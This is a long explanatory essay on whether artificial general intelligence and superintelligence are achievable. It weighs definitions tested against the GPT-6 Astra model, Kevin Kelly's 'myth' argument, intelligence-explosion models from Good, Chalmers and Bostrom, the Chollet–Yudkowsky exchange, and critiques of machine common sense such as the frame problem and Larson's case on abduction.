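# Artificial general intelligence: how far it has come, and whether superintelligence is a myth

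## What general AI and superintelligence mean, and where the myth claim comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does only one well-defined job, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, since an AI as good as the best AI researchers could work on its own successors. Some critics call the whole prospect a myth. *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth*, a short online article from Mind Matters in February 2020, states that view much more plainly than most.

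Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002, when few people in the field would talk about building thinking machines. Its meaning has changed since then, according to Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

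### Three definitions, tried on one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good test case for the definitions. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system must therefore be able to do most kinds of work, and do it without a person directing each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* applies both conditions to Astra and finds clearer progress in autonomy than in breadth. Given a goal, Astra can fill in forms, research a topic, build a website or install and repair software, largely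 on its own. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) based on realistic office work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows.

Those numbers do not establish whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares them with the scores of other models, not with those of human workers, so they cannot show that Astra outperforms people. Taken literally, "most economically valuable work" also includes nursing and bricklaying. Brockman's yes is a personal judgement, and OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

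ARC Prize, which builds tests of machine reasoning, cares more about learning than output. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that could do every existing office job but needed a million examples to learn the next one would not meet this definition, though it would arguably meet OpenAI's. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into simple turn-based games without instructions. Under one of the two test set-ups, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, whereas the definition covers any skill a human can learn.

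Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has the most demanding of the three definitions. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI is a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". That includes the rarest human achievements, such as proposing a new theory of physics as Einstein did or founding a new genre of art. He would also include physical skill, and therefore robotics. In that January interview he called the systems of the day "nowhere near" this standard. Astra came out eight months later, and he has since moved his forecast closer. But Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile from October 2026, reports that he expects AGI within two to three years, which means that Astra falls short of his definition.

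People could accept every published score for Astra and still reach any of these verdicts, largely because they differ on which humans the machine has to match. ARC Prize compares it with the median member of the public in a game, while Hassabis compares it with the best physicist and the best composer who ever lived. Much office work doesn't require that level of ability, so a machine could transform the labour market and still be well short of general by his standard.

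### How superintelligence differs

Breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is also superhuman, but it has almost no breadth. Superintelligence would need both breadth and superhuman ability in a single system, so a collection of narrow machines would not qualify.

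Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a machine able to do everything on his list would already be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that individual humans have produced new theories and new art with ordinary brains, so a machine that did the same would only have reached the human range. He reserves the word superintelligence for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging weather satellites directly into one's head.

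His answer is consistent, though it leaves the two ideas close together. No single person has been both Einstein and Mozart, so a machine that equalled the best human in each field would outdo every individual alive. It would still not be superintelligent if the term means far exceeding the best humans in nearly every field. OpenAI's AGI, a very capable worker, is much further from superintelligence. How much a forecast that AGI is near implies about superintelligence therefore depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2017 to the idea of a single scale of intelligence with humans partway up it, and the Mind Matters article adopts his objection.

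### From written rules to agents

In symbolic AI, the classical approach, people write down facts and rules and a program reasons from them. The AI critic Gary Marcus once asked whether an alligator could run the 100-metre hurdles. As the Mind Matters article describes it, programmers would first store statements about alligators, legs, races and measurements. The program would look up the relevant concepts, work out what running the race involves, identify the alligator's stubby legs as a problem, and answer no. This is deduction, so the answer is right if the stored facts and rules are right. The difficulty is that people have to write down everything that adults know and never bother to mention. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began that work in 1984. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost about $400 million, tried in the same decade to build machines that could hold a casual conversation,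 but did not succeed.

Data-driven AI starts from examples. Its main tool is the neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. Whatever the network encodes about alligators comes from the data, not from a rule someone wrote. Its conclusions are inductive, meaning that they generalise from past cases and can be wrong about a new one. In Mind Matters' *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, the computer scientist Erik J. Larson dates the field's big switch from deduction to induction to roughly 2000, when large amounts of data had made induction more productive.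 Hassabis counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a hybrid of the two approaches. It combined neural networks with a search procedure that people had designed.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the word that really came next, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log *p*, which raises *p*. A good guess at the next word often depends on facts about the world as well as on grammar, and Agüera y Arcas sees this as the reason such a narrow exercise can produce such a broad range of abilities. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward the sort of answer that people rate highly.

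Developers make a reasoning model by training a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A common method uses problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training raises the probability of the chains of steps that led to a correct result. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. Writing out the steps also lets the model use earlier results in later steps.

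An agent is a model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools. Software called a harness sends the model the goal and the current state, for instance a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click, a web search or a command. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result, and this loop repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

The weights usually stay fixed while an agent works, so anything it finds out has to be kept in the text it receives at each turn, which has a maximum length. Developers get around the limit with notes and summaries of earlier work. These arrangements strongly affect performance. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. Hassabis thinks the fixed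 weights are also one of the main problems researchers still have to solve to reach AGI. People keep learning from experience, but a method for letting a large model do so "has not been cracked yet", he told Kantrowitz. He named the same gap, along with memory and consistent reasoning, in an April 2026 interview described in the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

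### The 2020 article

Mind Matters published its article almost three years before ChatGPT was released. It argues that machines lack common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgement that nearly all adults have and rarely state, and that neither symbolic nor data-driven AI can supply it. On this view, a field that cannot build ordinary intelligence is hardly on the way to superintelligence.

The article is bylined "Mind Matters Analysis" and names no individual author. At the foot of the page, the publisher asks readers to support the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence and promises content "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ in kind, not just in degree, from everything else. A publisher with that commitment has a stake in machines falling short, which is a reason to check the article's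 claims, but not to dismiss them. The AI industry has a stake in the opposite view. Hassabis, who works in it, complained to Kantrowitz about turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain".

Larson, who also writes for Mind Matters, made much the same case at length in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 2021). His claim is more careful than the title suggests. In a passage from the book on the website Conversational Leadership, he calls the future of AI "a scientific unknown". The myth he rejects is that human-level AI is inevitable and that we are already on the path to it. He describes successes on narrow tasks as "picking the low-hanging fruit" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021), not as incremental progress toward general AI. He bases this view on an argument that current methods cannot perform a certain kind of inference.

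Sceptics like Larson could point to earlier predictions that had failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Each generation since has included people who predicted human-level AI and people who doubted it, according to *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis.

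The 2020 article makes three claims that evidence can bear on:

- Machines fail language questions that are easy for people. The main example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Who feared violence? Almost any native speaker past early childhood picks the councilmen, and picks the demonstrators if "feared" becomes "advocated". The article puts the best systems of 2016 at about 60% on such questions, where guessing gets about 50%. It also offers a looser standard, which is whether a system can get the gist of a newspaper's front page.
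- Neither approach can make any headway on common sense. This is much stronger than a claim about scores in one year, and steady improvement by either approach would be enough to refute it.
- Superintelligence is therefore not in sight. This is an inference, and it needs the further premise that no route to superintelligence goes around common sense. If superintelligence means exceeding people in nearly every cognitive domain, everyday judgement is surely one of them, so the premise looks safe.

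If machines have since acquired common sense, that removes only the article's reason for doubting superintelligence. There may be other reasons, and superintelligence could still be a long way off. Victories in chess or mathematics are weak evidence against the article by themselves, because its author grants that AI keeps solving problems people once thought unsolvable.

The systems the article describes are very different from those of December 2026, when several companies sell general-purpose agents built on reasoning models. Their results are uneven. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but less than 50% on the workflows of AutomationBench, where its predecessor scored 18.1%. People can cite such results to argue either that superintelligence is near or that it is a myth. How much a result supports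 either claim depends on the kind of evidence it is. The discussion below covers theoretical arguments, controlled tests, capability checklists, AI at work, and measured trends and forecasts, in that order.

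## Whether superintelligence is a coherent and reachable goal

Much of the 2020 article's case comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* first appeared in 2017 in the online magazine Backchannel, and *Wired* now hosts it. According to *The AI Cargo Cult*, a notice from the Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, his thesis is that people believe in the inevitable rise of superhuman AI because of misperceptions, not evidence.

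Kelly attributes five assumptions to believers in superintelligence and answers each with a counter-claim. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten lists the assumptions and counter-claims in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

| What Kelly thinks believers assume | What Kelly holds instead |
|---|---|
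| AI is already becoming smarter than people, exponentially fast | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how well other materials can emulate human thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
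| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress depends on other things besides intelligence |

Felten replies that every counter-claim could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it would only have to outperform us, not resemble a human mind or grow forever. That seems right for most of the counter-claims in the table. The one about cost, for instance, applies to copying human thought, which a chess engine doesn't need to do to win. But if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, superintelligence is not a coherent goal.

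### One scale or many abilities

Kelly is right that scores on separate abilities don't determine how much each ability should count toward overall intelligence. In Kelly's example, as the Mind Matters article retells it, a squirrel remembers where it buried hundreds of nuts and would beat Nobel laureates in a search for them, so by that measure squirrels are superintelligent. The squirrel would score higher than a laureate on nut recall but lower on almost all other abilities. To say which is more intelligent overall, someone has to decide how much weight to give each ability, and a judge who cared only about nuts would pick the squirrel.

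But that isn't enough to support his conclusion. Suppose a machine scores higher than people on every ability in the list. If its score on ability *i* is *x*ᵢ, the human score is *y*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ for every *i*, then Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is greater than Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ for any positive weights *w*ᵢ. Judges who disagree about the weights will still agree that the machine is ahead. Felten gives the example of baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at each of them, so we can say they are better players without a single scale of baseball ability.

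The machine needs less than this to reach a particular goal. To outdo the best chip designers, it has to be better at whatever chip design requires, but it can be bad at unrelated tasks such as finding nuts. Even a weakness in a relevant ability matters only if nothing else makes up for it. For example, a person who wrote down where nuts were buried could probably find them as well as a squirrel does.

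Kelly's point still applies to machines that are ahead of us on most abilities and behind on a few. There may be no fact about whether such machines are smarter than us overall, and no particular day on which they overtake us. Felten accepts this and expects machines to pass people gradually, on more and more dimensions. The Mind Matters article also fairly criticizes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in its account simply declares that future AI will surpass humans on all measures. Defining superintelligence as superiority on every dimension gives the word a clear meaning, but doesn't show that anyone can build it.

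In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that anyone will find a single correct measure of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, with no natural way to list or weight them, so for any formula that gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula gives a very different number. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and bad at others in a pattern unlike ours. They argue that people will probably keep an advantage somewhere as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's.

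This last step is the weak one. A different architecture is a reason to expect machines to be weak in odd places, but little reason to expect them to remain worse than people there. Pocket calculators work nothing like brains, yet people can no longer beat them at any kind of arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may turn out to be right, and today's uneven results fit their picture, but they are making a forecast about machines, not identifying a flaw in the concept of superintelligence. They also warn sceptics against reading too much into a single absurd mistake, since nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

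### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument that machines could far surpass us in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

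The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises that a critic can deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

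Chalmers offers two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, and with enough detail people should be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Someone who thinks the mind does things no physical mechanism could do will reject both. For everyone else they make a good case, but they give little indication of when human-level AI might arrive. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

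The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. A critic of this step has to hold that intelligence, or our ability to create it, reaches its limit at about the human level, which would be quite a coincidence.

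The step from AI+ to AI++ is much more doubtful. An AI+ designs a successor that is more intelligent by some fixed ratio, the successor does the same, and so on. At 10% per generation, 49 generations multiply intelligence by a hundred. This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a 10% gain instead leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

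Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. Both objections are right. Chalmers claims only a *prima facie* case, but his support for this premise is weak even by that standard.

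Chalmers also has a version of the argument for people who, like Kelly, deny that intelligence is one thing. An explosion seems to need a scale because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, only a quantity can grow exponentially. Chalmers replaces intelligence with a specific capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that helps systems create successors with more of it. A second capacity *H* stands for whatever we care about, such as solving scientific problems. If gains in *G* keep producing further gains in *G*, and large enough gains in *G* always bring some gain in *H*, both will explode.

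This avoids Kelly's objection, but the argument now depends heavily on the link between *G* and *H*. Chalmers calls the strength of that link an open question. The question has become a practical one as companies concentrate on coding and AI research in the hope that everything else will follow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls the jump from automated AI research to superintelligence in every domain "almost the default story of AI progress". But a machine could become extraordinarily good at writing training code and improve much less at diplomacy or laboratory biology.

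Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the same dispute into an equation, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence *I*. With constant recalcitrance, *I* grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate of change proportional to *I*². Thorstad reports that, on Bostrom's figures, intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

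Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites an economic study in which the research needed to sustain the doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

### Chollet's objection and the replies

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), the AI researcher François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the "brain" alone won't get a machine far. He also argued that science already improves itself, yet advances at a steady pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

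Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world is full of patterns, while nearly all possible problems have none. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does well on a coin with any bias, and on a fair coin it does only slightly worse than a guess of 50%, so it is more general than a fixed guess of 73%, which does well only on a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, and will soon notice a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads.

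So some methods can be more general than others in the world we live in, whatever the theorem implies about all possible worlds. Chollet also supported his argument in 2017 by observing that every existing AI was extremely specialised, which is no longer true of language models.

His argument from environment has stronger evidence. He notes that children who grow up without human culture do not acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that a mind may need some experience without needing a lot of it or taking long to gather it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. On IQ, he argues that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and a genius is weak evidence about a mind with a hundred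 times the hardware. The cleverest chimpanzee is also not much more impressive than other chimpanzees, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never reach the Moon.

The chimpanzee comparison defeats Chollet's inference from high-IQ people. Go is weaker support, because it has exact rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas learning to run a laboratory or a company requires waiting for real-world results. However, a language model is unlike a child brought up outside human culture, since it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

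Chollet also holds that civilisation as a whole designs AI, not any individual, so a single superhuman machine would add little. Yudkowsky points out that Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. People working together lose much of their combined ability in communication, and a machine might lose less.

The disagreement over research is harder to resolve because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite all the extra tools and people. Yudkowsky largely agrees about recent history and blames bureaucracy, without giving evidence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, shares some of Chollet's doubts but thinks that science has been accelerating, because computer simulations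 help physics and quantum physics helps to build computers. Yudkowsky's best evidence is world economic output, which has grown exponentially for a long time. This refutes Chollet's general claim that feedback loops in complex systems cannot produce exponential growth, but the economy also grew because it had more workers and machines.

Thorstad supports Chollet's position with data on drug research. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler finds the remaining ones harder to catch.

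Neither his argument nor Chollet's rules out an explosion. Once AI takes over AI research, a better AI is also a larger or better research workforce, whereas a discovery in physics does not double the number of physicists. So even if ideas keep getting harder to find, the effort available to find them can grow faster.

### A simple feedback model

A short calculation shows where the balance lies. It follows *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought. The paper holds computing power fixed and assumes that the research labour AI supplies is proportional to the level of software.

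Let *R* be all the research done so far and *A* the level of AI software. Assume that

A = R^r and dR/dt = kA

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 2, doubling total research quadruples the level of software. If *r* is 0.5, it raises the level by only 41%. Differentiating the first equation gives dA/dt = r × R^(r − 1) × dR/dt. Since R = A^(1/r), this becomes

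dA/dt = rk × A^(2 − 1/r)

The time *A* takes to double from a starting level A₀ is then proportional to A₀^(1/r − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Intuitively, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as productive, so the doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2.

| *r* | Research needed per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
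|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1,023 years |

Research gets harder in every row, but diminishing returns by themselves do not rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice the research effort of the one before. At *r* = 0.5, software improves by the same amount every year, which is the steady progress Chollet describes. Bostrom's *I*² would require an infinitely large *r*.

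Moore's law is Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Even so, that corresponds to an *r* of about 5, easily enough for acceleration if twice as many transistors meant twice as much research ability. Thorstad denies that it does, with good reason. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

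He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Kelly's worry about measurement still applies in a narrower form, because the *r* that matters depends on how much useful research a better system does, and neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure that directly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could outrun diminishing returns.

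At *r* = 2, the successive doubling times add up to only 3.4 years, after which *A* is infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Software performance is limited to the best that any program could get out of the available chips. An explosion that began close to that limit would be small, even if it were fast.

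Computing power is the most important thing the equations leave out. Researchers, human or artificial, have to run experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many at once. One way to allow for this is to make research proportional to A^λ, with λ below 1, so that doubling the workforce less than doubles the output. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1/λ. Yudkowsky guesses in the MIRI reply that running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster might speed up their progress only fifty-fold. That implies a λ of about 0.57 and raises the threshold for *r* from 1 to almost 1.8.

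Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however capable its designers are. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so the delays could shrink as software improves. This is plausible, but better algorithms would do much less to speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants, which an intelligence explosion would need once software could get no more out of the existing hardware.

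The equations also assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. Davidson's 2023 model, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allows for partial automation and for research on hardware. When automation is only partial, the remaining human work can limit the speedup. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest has to wait for them, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes. That tenth might well include deciding which results to trust and which experiments are worth running, and people will have to do it for as long as machines lack the judgement.

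## The argument that neither rules nor data can give a machine common sense

The oldest plan for giving machines everyday judgement was to supply them with knowledge as explicit statements. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed this in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). His proposed program, the advice taker, would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, so that people could improve it by adding a sentence instead of rewriting the code. He held that it would have common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of the facts it had.

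McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with the facts that McCarthy is at his desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It also has the rules that people can walk between places at home and drive between places in the county. Given the goal of getting him to the airport, it deduces that he should walk to the car and then drive.

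### Written rules and the frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a gap in this kind of reasoning, which they called the frame problem. Suppose the rule for walking is that anyone who walks from *x* to *y* is at *y* afterwards. After I walk to the car, the program can conclude that I am at the car. It can't conclude that the car is still at home, because its only statement about the car describes the situation before the walk, so it can't finish the plan. Someone has to add a rule that walking doesn't move cars, another that walking doesn't move airports, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties of the world there are 100,000 combinations, and almost all need a rule that the action leaves the property unchanged.

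An obvious remedy is a default rule that everything stays as it was unless some other rule changes it. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this rule can fail even in a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. We expect the victim to die, which breaks the default once, since the victim stops being alive. But the logic also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, in which case the victim survives. That breaks the default only once too, so the default gives the program no way to choose the sensible version over the other.

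Raymond Reiter found a solution in 1991 that works for many such cases. He wrote one rule for each property, listing everything that can change it. For example, the car is at home after an action if someone has just driven it there, or if it was there before and nobody has just driven it away. That takes 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. However, the rule is right only if the list is complete, and this one leaves out theft and towing. Reiter's method reduces the number of rules, but the person writing them still has to think of everything that might matter. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for this wider difficulty.

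Douglas Lenat tried to give a machine common sense by writing it all down. His staff typed everyday knowledge into Cyc in a logical language, such as the facts that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually hold enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By his death in 2023, it held tens of millions of rules and facts and had taken around 2,000 person-years of work. His company found commercial uses for Cyc, but it never reached the point of teaching itself.

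Japan's Fifth Generation project is weaker evidence against written rules, although Mind Matters gives it more prominence. The Japanese government ran the project for about ten years from 1982. The engineers wanted to build computers that would carry out logical deductions in parallel and very fast, and they succeeded. But fast deduction is little use without the right premises, and the project put much more effort into the machinery than into everyday knowledge. Its failure to produce a conversational computer shows mainly that symbolic AI's problem was not a lack of speed.

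The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that typing in facts and rules would never give a machine common sense. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued that much of what people know is know-how, such as how far to stand from someone in a conversation, and that we don't follow rules, even unconsciously, when we use it. Someone could write down a rule about distance, but it would need exceptions for lifts, hospitals and funerals. The program would then need more rules to recognise when each exception applies, and those rules would have exceptions too.

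Cyc's history fits this objection well but doesn't prove it, since Lenat could always say that Cyc needed more rules. But the objection is about knowledge that people write down, and a neural network can learn a skill that nobody has put into words. For example, networks easily tell a cat from a small dog in a photograph, although nobody can state the rules for doing it. Dreyfus was more sympathetic to neural networks than to symbolic AI, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs. This objection is much less secure than the one against rules, because it depends on how the networks turn out to behave.

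### The alligator and the limits of counting

The case against data begins with Marcus's question of whether an alligator can run hurdles. A program could search the web for pages that say alligators can and pages that say they can't, then give the more common answer. But before Marcus asked the question in 2013, both counts would have been about zero. As Mind Matters points out, statistical methods rely on high frequencies, which are missing here.

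Collecting more text hardly helps. Ten thousand kinds of animal and ten thousand activities make a hundred million pairs, and people will never write about most of them. A program could answer "no" whenever it finds no record of a pair. That answer would be right about the alligator, but it would be wrong if the question were whether a giraffe could knock over a birdbath.

This argument works against counting, but a neural network doesn't have to count whole pairs. It turns each word into a list of numbers, and training gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways. The web has plenty of sentences about alligators' short legs and about the height of hurdles. A network can in principle combine the two even if no page in its training data mentions both alligators and hurdles.

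Erik Larson made the objection more general in an interview with TechTalks, published as *Abductive inference*. If a machine learns only from data, he said, "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", and many inferences that people make are not. If he means that the data must contain the conclusion itself, this is false of any system that can combine what it has learned. The weaker claim, that the data must contain the facts needed to reach the conclusion, is true, but it also applies to people, who can't answer Marcus's question if they have never heard of alligators.

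None of this shows that a given network combines the ingredients correctly. Marcus's question is no longer a reliable test of this, because it has been on the web since 2013 and a model may have seen the answer. Researchers need a fair number of new questions.

### Larson's argument about inference

Larson's 2021 book doesn't rest on missing data alone. It has a more ambitious argument, which would apply however much text a machine had read:

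1. General intelligence needs abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain what one has observed.
2. Symbolic AI performs deduction, and machine learning performs induction.
3. Neither of these, nor any combination of them, yields abduction.
4. So no known path leads to AGI.

The TechTalks article illustrates abduction with a wet street, and the same street will do for all three inferences.

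| Inference | What we start from | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Street-washing tankers make streets wet, and a tanker washed this street | This street is wet |
| Induction | On many mornings the street was wet after a tanker had passed | Tankers make streets wet |
| Abduction | The street is wet, but the sun is out and the pavement is dry. A tanker stands nearby | The tanker washed the street |

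Abduction is reasoning from an effect back to a possible cause, such as from a wet street to rain. It would be a fallacy if treated as deduction, because a burst pipe could also have wetted the street. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term in the 19th century. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form, which only produces a plausible hypothesis, from a strong form, which picks the best of several.

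**Does general intelligence need abduction?** Doctors, mechanics and detectives reason from effects to causes, as does anyone who wonders why a friend is late. A machine that could not produce good explanations would not match people across most cognitive tasks, but a machine might produce them differently than we do. In his review for The Wire Science, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case*, Viraj Kulkarni accepts the argument about abduction but objects that Larson treats human intelligence as the only kind and never defines "intelligence". The first premise is therefore strong if it requires only good explanations, but much weaker if it requires a machine to reach them the way people do.

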